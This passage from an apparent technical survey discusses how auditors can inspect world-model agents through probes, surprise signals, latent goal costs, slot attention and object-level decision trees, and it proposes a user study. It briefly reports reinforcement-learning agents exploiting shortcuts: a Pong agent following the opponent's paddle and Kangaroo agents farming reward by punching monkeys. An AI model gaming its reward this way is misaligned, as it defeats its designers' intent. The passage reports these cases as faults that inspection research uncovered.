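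For an audit, it seems better to train the probe only on real images than on predicted latents labeled with the true outcomes. A probe trained on predicted latents can learn to correct the model's errors. If the model regularly predicts that the block will stop 2 cm too early, the probe can learn to add the 2 cm, and the auditor would then read roughly what is going to happen instead of the prediction the planner uses. With a probe trained on real images, the auditor can use latent rollout consistency to decide how many steps ahead to trust the readings.

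### Readable is not the same as used

Reading a quantity accurately from a model's prediction doesn't show that the prediction depends on that quantity. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence separately in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*. They built PokeWorld, a simulation in which a robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The object looks the same in every episode, but its mass, drag (how quickly it slows down) and stiffness vary. A model can infer these only from the object's motion and from touch.

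One test is the usual linear probe. The other compares two slopes:

S = (change in the forecast per unit of the quantity) / (change in the true outcome per unit of the quantity),

with the other conditions held constant. Suppose each extra kilogram really shortens a push by 10 cm, and the model's forecast shortens by 2 cm. Then S is 0.2. A model that ignores mass has an S of 0, and one that responds to it as the physics does has an S of 1.

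The linear probe and the model's predictions gave conflicting results for both models. In one model, the probe recovered little about drag, with an R² of 0.12 on episodes with contact, compared with 0.41 for an estimator trained on the raw sensor data. Yet the model's predicted glide distances shortened with drag almost exactly as they should (S = 1.04). An auditor relying on the probe would have concluded that the model encoded little about drag. A second model was trained with extra targets designed to make drag readable. Its probe recovered drag from gliding objects almost perfectly, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

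The result for mass was similar to the second result, but less extreme. The extra targets raised the probe's R² from 0.10 to 0.48 and S from 0.05 to 0.23, but the predicted effect of a push still depended far too weakly on mass and became no more accurate. Tan and colleagues then kept the latent unchanged and trained a new prediction network directly on the difference that a push makes. Its error was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for a network trained in the usual way to predict future latents. The latent already contained much of the information, but the usual training had not led the predictor to use it.

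Their results also give reason to doubt that a model has learned a quantity just because a probe can read it. On data from a real robot, a probe recovered the current wrist force from an untrained network with an R² of 0.91, because the network received the force as an input. The R² was below zero after training on visual prediction alone, and 0.88 when the model also had to predict force.

Tan and colleagues did not test slots, but the distinction should carry over, because a slot predictor can also ignore part of what its input vectors contain. For example, the red block's mass could be readable from its slot even if the model predicts the same push for any mass. Slots do make it easier to test what a forecast depends on, because an auditor can replace the blue block's slot alone. In a single vector, the auditor would have to change the numbers along the directions that a probe uses, which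 could also alter how the red block is represented. With a simulator, an auditor can test either design more cleanly by rendering the scene again with the blue block somewhere else.

### Surprise at impossible events

A simpler warning signal than probes, and one that needs no labels, is the distance between the model's predicted next latent and the encoding of the next camera image. This distance measures how surprising the image is. LeWorldModel tests the signal in three environments by changing recordings halfway through, either moving objects to random places, which is physically impossible, or changing an object's colour.

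LeWorldModel's surprise rose sharply when objects jumped, and the increase was statistically significant in all three environments. Colour changes produced a weaker rise that was not significant. DINO-WM's surprise rose for both kinds of change in Two-Room and Push-T, but for neither in OGBench-Cube, possibly because the small cube takes up few of the patches.

LeWorldModel's measured surprise rises more for impossible motion than for a change of colour. But in the retest by Nazirjonov and colleagues, its planning on Push-T collapsed when objects had unfamiliar colours. The surprise test changed the colour in the middle of a recording, while the planning test used unfamiliar colours from the start, so the results are compatible, but low surprise is no evidence that the planner can cope with the scene.

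The signal also comes too late to stop the action that caused it, because it needs the next camera image. For LeWorldModel it is a single number, which doesn't show whether the red block, the blue block or the arm did something unexpected. A patch-based model could give one number for each patch, which would show where in the image the unexpected change happened. A slot-based model could give one for each object, if its slots are well-bound and the auditor matches them correctly.

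### DINO-WM and the button that was not pressed

DINO-WM avoids collapse more simply than LeWorldModel. Its encoder stays fixed while the predictor learns, so the encoder can't change to make prediction easier.

Suppose an auditor decodes a long DINO-WM rollout and sees the arm press a button, but the real arm stops just short. This example is invented but realistic, since Spieler and colleagues reported no successes for DINO-WM on their button task. The auditor can't tell from the picture alone where the error arose. The predictor may have wrongly predicted that the button would go down. Or the features may hardly distinguish a pressed button from one that the gripper almost touches, and the decoder may have drawn the image more common in its training data.

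The auditor can narrow this down by encoding and then decoding the camera image of the real arm beside the unpressed button. If the decoded picture shows the button pressed, the error is in the decoder or the features. If it shows the button unpressed, the error is probably in the prediction.

Slots would have made the discrepancy quicker to find by giving the button its own cost term and decoded picture, but they would not have corrected the prediction. Slot-MPC uses slots, and its arm also tends to stop too early. Because the button stays in place, the few patches around it serve almost as well as a slot. Slots help more when an object moves from patch to patch.

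### DreamerV3: good play with a poor model

It is well documented that agents can play the video game Pong competently while their world models generate false pictures. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents with scene-level world models, including DreamerV3, and then examined the models separately. A outside policy trained in the real game chose the actions while each model generated the pictures. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's rollouts. In others, it reversed direction for no reason or a paddle vanished.

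They also trained a new policy entirely inside each finished model and tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. With DreamerV3, the original agent scored −5.5 and the new policy scored −20.9. With STORM, another agent, the score dropped from 18.7 to −21. With three of the other models, the new policy scored about 30 points lower than the original agent.

DreamerV3 can play well with such a model, which it uses to generate practice for a policy. The trained policy then chooses actions without running any rollouts. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may only have to be right near the situations the policy currently meets, since new real experience keeps correcting it. Their results partly supported this. When they stopped updating the model early but kept training the policy, DreamerV3 got worse, but at least one other agent did not.

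DreamerV3's decoded rollouts may help show an auditor what the policy practised on, but they are limited as explanations of its actions because the agent did not consult them before it moved. The current latent state is more relevant because the policy takes it as input. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed this latent state on CartPole and found that it represents velocity much less accurately when the model learns from pixels than when it receives the true state. Giving the pixel version the true velocities did not improve its rollouts, although the same change helped LeWorldModel and a third model, TD-MPC2.

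TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards, also shows that a model can earn high reward without accurate rollouts. One version with added velocities scored 865 on CartPole, about the same as the version that received the full true state, but its latent rollout consistency after 30 steps was only 5%. LeWorldModel's predictions from ordinary images were still 97% consistent after ten steps, but it scored only 151 because swinging up the pole requires planning further ahead than it could predict accurately.

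The ball probably vanishes because it covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the model's image reconstruction error. Lu and colleagues added a loss that averages the error only inside the ball's outline, which comes from a segmentation model. In a controlled comparison, this raised the score of policies trained inside DreamerV3's model from −19.2 to −13.4, and the ball stayed visible in the rollout they show. The added loss supervises the model at the object level without using object-level latents. Like the probes, it requires someone to know in advance that the ball matters.

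### A small distance to a goal that is hard to reach

To learn why the planner preferred one prediction over the others, an auditor who has read them correctly still has to look at the cost. In scene-level models, the cost is usually a distance between latents. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) shows how misleading this distance can be, using a patch-based model with features from I-JEPA, another pretrained image network. In the paper's DotWall task, a ball has to reach a goal and may have to go through a doorway into the next room.

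When the ball is next to the goal but on the wrong side of the wall, the image looks almost like the goal image, so the cost is low. Heading for the doorway often raises the cost at first, so a planner with short rollouts tends to stay by the wall. With the original cost, the planner succeeded in 4 of 23 cases where the wall blocked the direct path.

A small network, called an adapter, corrects this by transforming the patch vectors before the planner compares them. It learned from the order of pictures in successful attempts, where later pictures should usually have a lower cost than earlier ones. Training began with starting positions close to the goal, where the original cost worked, and gradually moved outwards. Success rose from 54% to 98% over 50 test cases, and the planner solved 22 of the 23 cases with the wall in the way. In a second maze, success rose from 82% to 96%. The encoder,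 world model and search settings were the same with and without the adapter, so the original cost caused most of the earlier failures.

An auditor could have found this fault without object slots. Mylonas and Spyropoulos rendered the ball at every permitted position and mapped the cost of each image. In four new layouts of the rooms, they compared pairs of positions on the far side of the wall. The original cost ranked the position with the shorter route as better in 48.5% of pairs, no better than chance, while the adapted cost did so in 77.1%. Maps made with DINOv2, the encoder in DINO-WM, had similar faults.

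The same method could give an object-level view of any scene-level cost. With a simulator, an auditor could move only the blue block to different positions and plot how the cost changes. The plot would show how much the planner could lower the cost by moving that block. Unlike the terms of an object-wise cost, the plots for different objects would not generally add up to the total cost, because the effect of moving one block may depend on where the other one is.

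An object-wise cost would not have solved the original problem, because the ball's slot would still be close to its goal slot when only the wall separated the ball from its goal. The auditor might still misread a correctly labelled ball term as the distance left to travel. The adapter at least doesn't make the cost harder to break down, since the cost is still an average of squared differences, one for each patch.

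### Latents with most of the meaning in which numbers are zero

Changing the form of a single vector can also make it more readable. *LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) modifies LeWorldModel so that its latents contain no negative numbers and many exact zeros. On average, about 30% to 65% of the numbers are active (nonzero). An auditor can therefore look at which numbers are active separately from how large they are.

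In a test environment, a dot moved through zones where different forces pushed it. Which numbers were active predicted the current zone with 94% to 99% accuracy, even when nothing in the picture marked the zones. The sizes of the numbers predicted the dot's position better than which ones were active. The model had separated which rules of motion applied from where the dot was, without labels for either. AXIOM similarly separates its motion rules from its object positions, but its designers built in that separation.

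Sparse latents don't seem to hurt planning. On Push-T, they did about as well as ordinary latents with a large predictor and much better, by up to 57 percentage points, with some simpler predictors.

Kuang and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern on OGBench-Cube, where the interesting change is the moment at which the gripper touches the cube. They measured how much the active set changes between frames with the Jaccard index,

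J = (numbers active in both frames) / (numbers active in at least one).

If numbers 1, 4 and 7 are active in one frame and 1, 4 and 9 in the next, J is 2/4, and the change is 1 − J, or 0.5. In the basic model, this change correlated at 0.87 with the arm's movement and only 0.05 with contact, so the active set mostly tracked the arm's motion.

Adding a loss that encourages the active set to stay the same between frames lowered the correlation with the arm's movement to 0.40, and raised the correlation with contact to 0.61 and with the cube's movement to 0.80. An auditor could use such a signal to find the steps of a rollout where the model expects the gripper to touch something, but would first have to check it against labelled contacts. Planning success was the same with and without the extra loss, so the auditor could not have used it to tell which of the two signals they were looking at.

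## SOLD, SCoBots and PerceptTwin: what inspectors learned from object-level views

An object-level view of an agent is useful to an auditor if it helps them find or predict errors. Most evidence so far is about models rather than people, such as how accurately a probe reads a position or how closely a mask fits a block. AXIOM's developers used reward maps to diagnose their agents, but they had built the system themselves. SOLD, SCoBots and PerceptTwin come closer to testing whether such views help, though only PerceptTwin includes a user study.

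### Attention pictures from SOLD

SOLD learns behaviour inside a slot-based world model. SAVi, the slot encoder that Slot-MPC also uses, turns each image into slots, and a transformer predicts the next slots from earlier slots and actions. The policy network, or actor, is trained on 15-step rollouts inside this model. As with DreamerV3, the trained actor chooses actions without running rollouts. An auditor therefore has no rejected plans or cost terms to examine, but can still inspect the actor's attention.

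The actor is itself a transformer with four layers. It takes in every slot from every time step so far, together with an extra output vector for each step, from which it computes the action. To trace the attention weights back through all four layers, *SOLD* uses Attention Rollout, a method that Abnar and Zuidema published in 2020. In its standard form it computes

R = ½(A₄ + I) · ½(A₃ + I) · ½(A₂ + I) · ½(A₁ + I),

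where Aₗ holds the attention weights of layer l, averaged over its parallel sets, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for what each vector keeps of its own content. Suppose the output vector takes 0.4 of its content from the robot's position in the last layer, and that position had taken 0.5 of its content from the cube in the layer before. The cube then gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by this route, on top of whatever it gets directly. SOLD's developers multiply each slot's total by the slot's mask and lay the result over the decoded picture, so that the objects with the most attention light up.

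In one such picture, the robot has to push a green cube to a red sphere. The actor attends mostly to the robot and the cube, and disregards the other blocks at every time step. Although the sphere has been out of sight for 15 steps, the actor still attends to its slot from the last frame in which it was visible. In a lifting task, the gripper and the target block get the most attention. The plain-language summary of *SOLD* suggests that this could make robots more interpretable, because people can see which objects a robot attends to when it selects an action.

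The pictures need careful reading because they combine attention with masks. A hidden object has an almost empty mask, so attention to its current slot would hardly show, even if that slot still stores the object's position. A large object also lights up more pixels than a small one that gets the same attention. An auditor would do better with a list of attention values, one per slot and time step, next to the decoded slots.

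SOLD benefits from its slots. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs. The version without slots stores the scene in a single vector of 512 numbers.

| Task | SOLD | Without slots | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the red sphere | 97.9% | 83.2% | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Reach the reddest sphere | 91.1% | 39.2% | 45.6% | 79.1% |
| Push a specified block | 82.8% | 75.2% | 97.1% | 72.7% |
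| Lift a specified block | 85.8% | 22.9% | 96.7% | 87.6% |
| Reach the odd one out | 91.8% | 11.3% | 14.6% | 31.4% |
| Reach the only colour that occurs once among five | 69.6% | 5.1% | 13.9% | 15.7% |
| Push the odd one out | 80.6% | 10.5% | 70.0% | 12.2% |
| Lift the odd one out | 56.4% | 0.7% | 33.9% | 9.8% |

The version without slots has about five times as many parameters as SOLD, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain its failures. DreamerV3 does better than SOLD at pushing and lifting a specified block, but SOLD has the highest score on all five tasks in which the robot must compare colours to find its target, though its score on the last of these varied by 25 points between training runs. These results are good evidence that slots help an actor compare objects, but they don't show that a person can see how it compares them.

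Decoded slots did reveal one fault in SOLD. Its encoder, SAVi, first learns from recordings of random movements, in which the robot rarely lifts a block. With the encoder frozen after this training, the decoded picture of the target block dissolved as the gripper raised it. In another example, the encoder merged a lifted blue block with the blue parts of the arm, and the decoded picture showed a piece of arm between the gripper's fingers. Side-by-side pictures in *SOLD* show that training the encoder further on the robot's own experience solved the problem.

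An auditor could have found this error without slots, because the picture of the whole scene was wrong too. The slot's own picture also shows that the fault lies in the representation of the target block. The fix makes more work for auditors because the encoder keeps changing during training. A slot that held one whole block earlier may no longer do so, and someone has to check again.

### Whether attention explains a decision

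The claim that people can see why SOLD acts as it does depends on attention being a faithful explanation, which language-processing researchers have debated for years. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that read a text and then attend to some of its words to classify it. They compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the word, and how much the output changes when the word is left out.

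The agreement was weak. On movie reviews, the rank correlation with the first measure was about 0.37, so the two rankings put roughly 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation with the second measure was about 0.30. Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that gave the same output. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to the word "waste", but when they moved the attention to "was" and kept everything else fixed, the output stayed the same.

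One explanation is that the network processes the whole text before it computes attention, so its vector for "was" already contains information about nearby words. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that encodes each word separately, the correlation on movie reviews rose to about 0.65. The same should hold for slots. If each slot holds one object, attention to it is informative in the first layer of SOLD's actor, but after that layer the vectors mix information from different slots. Attention Rollout is meant to account for this mixing, but it assumes that information flows in proportion to the attention weights, and a slot can get a large weight while contributing little that later layers use.

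Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the conclusion drawn from the alternative weights. The network learned its attention together with its other parts, so replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, gives something no trained network would produce. They also argued that attention offers one possible explanation of an output, and is not worthless just because another exists.

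Their own tests had mixed results. On movie reviews, making all the attention weights equal lowered the network's score only from 0.90 to 0.88, so attention could hardly explain much there. But the learned weights did carry information. A simple model that processes each word separately scored 0.91 with them, compared with 0.86 with equal weights and 0.70 with weights from a network trained to give the same outputs with different attention weights. On one set of medical records, however, these alternative weights worked as well as the learned ones.

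The dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. An auditor who asks what made the arm swerve needs the true explanation of that action, not just a plausible one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) similarly recommends methods designed to measure the influence of inputs on the output when the aim is to show faithfully which inputs mattered. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the debate is unlikely to end soon.

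Attention may also fail to help people even when it agrees with other measures of importance. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) asked how well attention-based explanations increase human trust and reliance in such cases, and concluded from experiments with people that attention cannot serve as an explanation. More trust is a doubtful goal for an audit, though, because people should rely on a system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

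### Changing a slot to see whether the action changes

For SOLD, an experiment could settle much of this without a general theory of attention. As with C-JEPA's predictor, an auditor can replace one object's slot and measure how far the output, here the action, moves:

Eₖ = ‖(μ(Z) − μ(Z₋ₖ)) / σ(Z)‖.

Here Z is the full history of slots, Z₋ₖ is the same history with object k replaced, μ is the actor's mean action, and σ is its spread. Using σ puts the change on the scale of the actor's ordinary randomness. If the attention picture is faithful, objects with high attention should tend to have a high Eₖ. SOLD does not report such a test.

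The auditor has to replace the object at every time step, because otherwise the actor could use information about it from an earlier frame, as it seems to do with the hidden sphere. A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the actor received in training, in which case a large reaction to it would be weak evidence that the object mattered. SOLD's scenes contain varying numbers of objects and SAVi leaves spare slots empty, so the auditor can use an empty slot from the same encoder instead.

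Odd-one-out tasks allow a better test because the right answer is known. Suppose a scene contains two green spheres and a red one, and the robot moves towards the red one. The auditor changes one green sphere to red in the simulator, encodes the new image and copies only that sphere's slot into the original set of slots. The remaining green sphere is now the odd one out, so the arm should turn towards it. An attention map might look the same before and after the change, since the actor has to attend to all three spheres either way.

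The auditor can then run the actor on all the slots from the new image. If the arm turns towards the green sphere with the full set but not with the single copied slot, the other slots probably contained information about the changed sphere's colour. The test would check both whether the slots are well-bound and whether the actor uses them.

### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

SCoBots provide a case in which inspection exposed a fault that its developers had not known about. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced these agents, whose name stands for "successive concept bottleneck agents", and trained them on nine Atari games. A SCoBot makes each decision in three stages:

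1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with named properties such as type, position, size and colour.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance from the player's paddle to the ball.
3. A decision tree chooses the action by comparing properties and relations with thresholds.

A small neural network first learns by trial and error, and a separate algorithm then turns it into the tree that plays the game. The path through the tree is therefore an exact account of how the agent reached a decision. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

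A SCoBot is a policy with no planner or world model, so an auditor can inspect the reasons for its actions but has no predictions to check. Delfosse and colleagues got its objects from OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions from the game's memory almost without error. Because this method doesn't use slots, the problems of merged and split slots do not arise.

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When Delfosse and colleagues read a decision path from their Pong agent, they found that it chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, and the two heights have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

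Delfosse and colleagues confirmed the shortcut with two modified versions of the game. In the first, the opponent is invisible but still plays, and both the SCoBot and ordinary deep networks trained on pixels dropped to the level of random play. A missing paddle might also confuse an agent simply because it is unfamiliar. The second version avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball.

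The deep networks' importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that matter to a decision, had not revealed this fault. They marked the player, the ball and the opponent, all of which a sensible player would watch. The maps show where an agent looks but not which relation it uses, and SOLD's attention pictures have the same limitation. The relation was visible in the decision tree, which led the researchers to the fault that the deep networks shared. An agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which might also help explain how DreamerV3 can play Pong even though, as Lu and colleagues found, the ball disappears from its rollouts.

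Delfosse and colleagues corrected this simply by removing the opponent from the agent's list of objects. The resulting agent could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent, and it learned to win with steep shots that the opponent has trouble catching. This edit isn't possible in a deep network, which has no explicit list of objects.

Inspection was less essential in the other example, Kangaroo. In this game, a mother kangaroo should climb to rescue her joey, but agents score more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. Anyone who watches the game can see this behavior. Adding a reward for getting closer to the joey led the agent to complete the level.

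SCoBots made decisions readable with little loss in performance. They did about as well as deep networks or better on all nine games, although some had help from hand-picked objects or added rewards. Replacing the perfect object positions with noisy ones and dropping 5% of detections noticeably hurt only the Kangaroo agent. But that test used the neural version of the agents, so it doesn't show how well a decision tree would perform with noisy or missing objects.

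*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents (2024)*, a follow-up to SCoBots, replaces the game's memory with an object extractor trained without labels, and the tree with a set of rules. This brings SCoBots closer to systems that discover their own objects, but the explanation then also depends on the extractor. For example, a rule that moves the paddle towards the ball is misleading if the extractor sometimes mistakes part of the scoreboard for the ball.

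The Pong case is the best evidence here that object-level inspection can find an unknown fault, but it is a single success by the people who built the agent. Delfosse and colleagues did not test whether outsiders would have spotted the problem in the tree, or measure how many faults a reader would miss. They also note that irrelevant properties make a tree harder to inspect, so the result may depend on Pong having so few objects.

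### What 93 people could predict from PerceptTwin

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) simulates a robot's plan so that a person or another program can check it before the robot acts. It starts from a map that the robot has made of a real scene. Separate perception tools supply the objects. SAM outlines them, and a language model describes them. PerceptTwin then generates a 3D model of each object, places it where the robot saw it, and uses a language model to determine which actions the object allows. Each action has conditions. To open a fridge, for instance, the robot must be near it and have its only hand free.

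The plans come from a language model that receives the scene as text, so the simulation is not the planner's own world model. It can show what would probably happen if the robot carried out the plan, but not what the planner predicted or why it chose that plan.

In the user study, 93 participants predicted whether a robot's plans would succeed. Everyone saw a picture of the scene. In the baseline condition they also watched a video of the robot's map, a cloud of coloured points seen from several sides. In the other condition they also watched a simulated video of the robot carrying out the plan. The study had two kinds of question. In "logic" questions, the robot could perform every action, but the final arrangement might be wrong. In "consistency" questions, the plan failed partway through, for example because the robot's hand was full.

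| Scene | Plan | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Rebuild a tower in a new order | Logic | Success |
| Blocks | Rebuild a tower in a new order | Logic | Failure |
| Blocks | Pick up all the blocks before putting any down | Consistency | Failure |
| Cones | Put a traffic cone on a dumpster too high for the robot | Consistency | Failure |
| Kitchen | Open the fridge while holding an object | Consistency | Failure |

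Participants answered both kinds of question more accurately with the simulation, but the improvement was statistically significant only for consistency. Gauthier and colleagues report an average gain of up to 18% for consistency, while the project page for *PerceptTwin* (2026) reports up to 8%. Neither source gives the accuracy in each condition, so it is unclear how often participants were still wrong.

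Even the higher figure is modest, given how much the simulation helped. Gauthier and colleagues expected a strong effect because the simulation can display an error message when an action fails, so some participants may simply have read the answer. All three consistency plans failed, so a person who became more pessimistic after watching the simulation would have scored better on them without understanding the plans better. The logic questions are a fairer test of understanding, and the evidence from them is weak.

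The study also doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing objects. The simulated video has solid objects, a moving robot and error messages that the baseline lacks, and any of these could have helped. A fairer comparison would show the same movements once with separate objects and once as a moving cloud of points.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people misjudged plans partly because "pick up" means something different to a person with two hands, even though participants knew that the robot had one arm. Someone putting a mug in the fridge can pick up the mug and then open the door, but the robot has to open the door first. The planner's language model made similar mistakes, perhaps because it learned from human text. A readable action name can thus mislead people, just as a readable slot name can.

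The simulation could mislead viewers in other ways that the study did not test. Actions that change an object's state update only the text description, so a sliced pepper still looks whole. A cheaper method of finding 3D models, which the study did not use, turned a van into a pickup truck. The simulation was not wrong about any of the five plans, so the results can't show whether people would notice a bad simulation or believe it.

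PerceptTwin also has a machine inspector, which uses objects more directly. This inspector, a language model called the judge, compares a list of object properties before and after the simulated plan. In one case it rejected a plan because the bell pepper was on top of the cooler instead of inside it. With up to five rounds of feedback from the judge and the action conditions, plan success rose from 24% to 88% for GPT-5 and from 8% to 48% for a smaller model. But the judge twice identified the objects correctly and misinterpreted the task, rejecting a tower of blocks for not being inside a box when no instruction required it.

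### The missing experiment on learned slots

PerceptTwin's participants saw objects from a segmentation model, and SCoBots get their objects from the game's memory. OP3, Slot-MPC and SOLD learn their objects, but their papers don't study whether people can use these learned objects to find or predict errors. Such a study could be done with existing planners.

It would need two planners that perform equally well but differ in the quality of their slots. The retest of C-JEPA by Nazirjonov and colleagues supplies a suitable pair. On Push-T, one model with clean SlotContrast slots and another with fragmented VideoSAUR slots both succeeded in 85.3% of trials. Researchers would have to train an image decoder for each, since the planners work without one. They could then show participants one of three views:

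- the camera image, the goal image and a decoded rollout of the whole scene
- the same, with a mask, a decoded rollout and a cost term for each slot
- the same as the second view, but with cost terms taken from a different decision

The third view is a placebo that shows the wrong cost terms. If people do as well with it as with the right terms, the right terms don't help them understand the decision.

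Participants asked which of two plans the planner preferred could add up the cost terms and answer correctly without understanding the planner, much as PerceptTwin's viewers could read an error message. It would be better to show them one decision and ask about a changed scene, for example whether the disc would still go round the left side of the block if the block were turned by 90 degrees. The researchers can find the true answer by making the change in the simulator and rerunning the planner with the same random draws. The answer should be "yes" in half of the cases, so that always giving the same answer scores no better than chance.

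Participants should also say how confident they are and whether they think each slot holds the object it seems to hold. A careful inspector would notice the bad masks in fragmented slots and become less confident. It would be worrying if participants were as confident with fragmented slots as with clean ones but wrong more often.

The study need not be very large. Suppose the slot view raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. To detect this difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group must provide about

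(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353 answers.

Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, so the study needs more of them. If each participant answers 20 questions and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.05, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 690 answers or 35 people per group. Three views and two planners make six groups, or 210 people. Testing whether the slot view helps more with clean slots than with fragmented ones would take about twice as many people, again assuming a 10-point difference.
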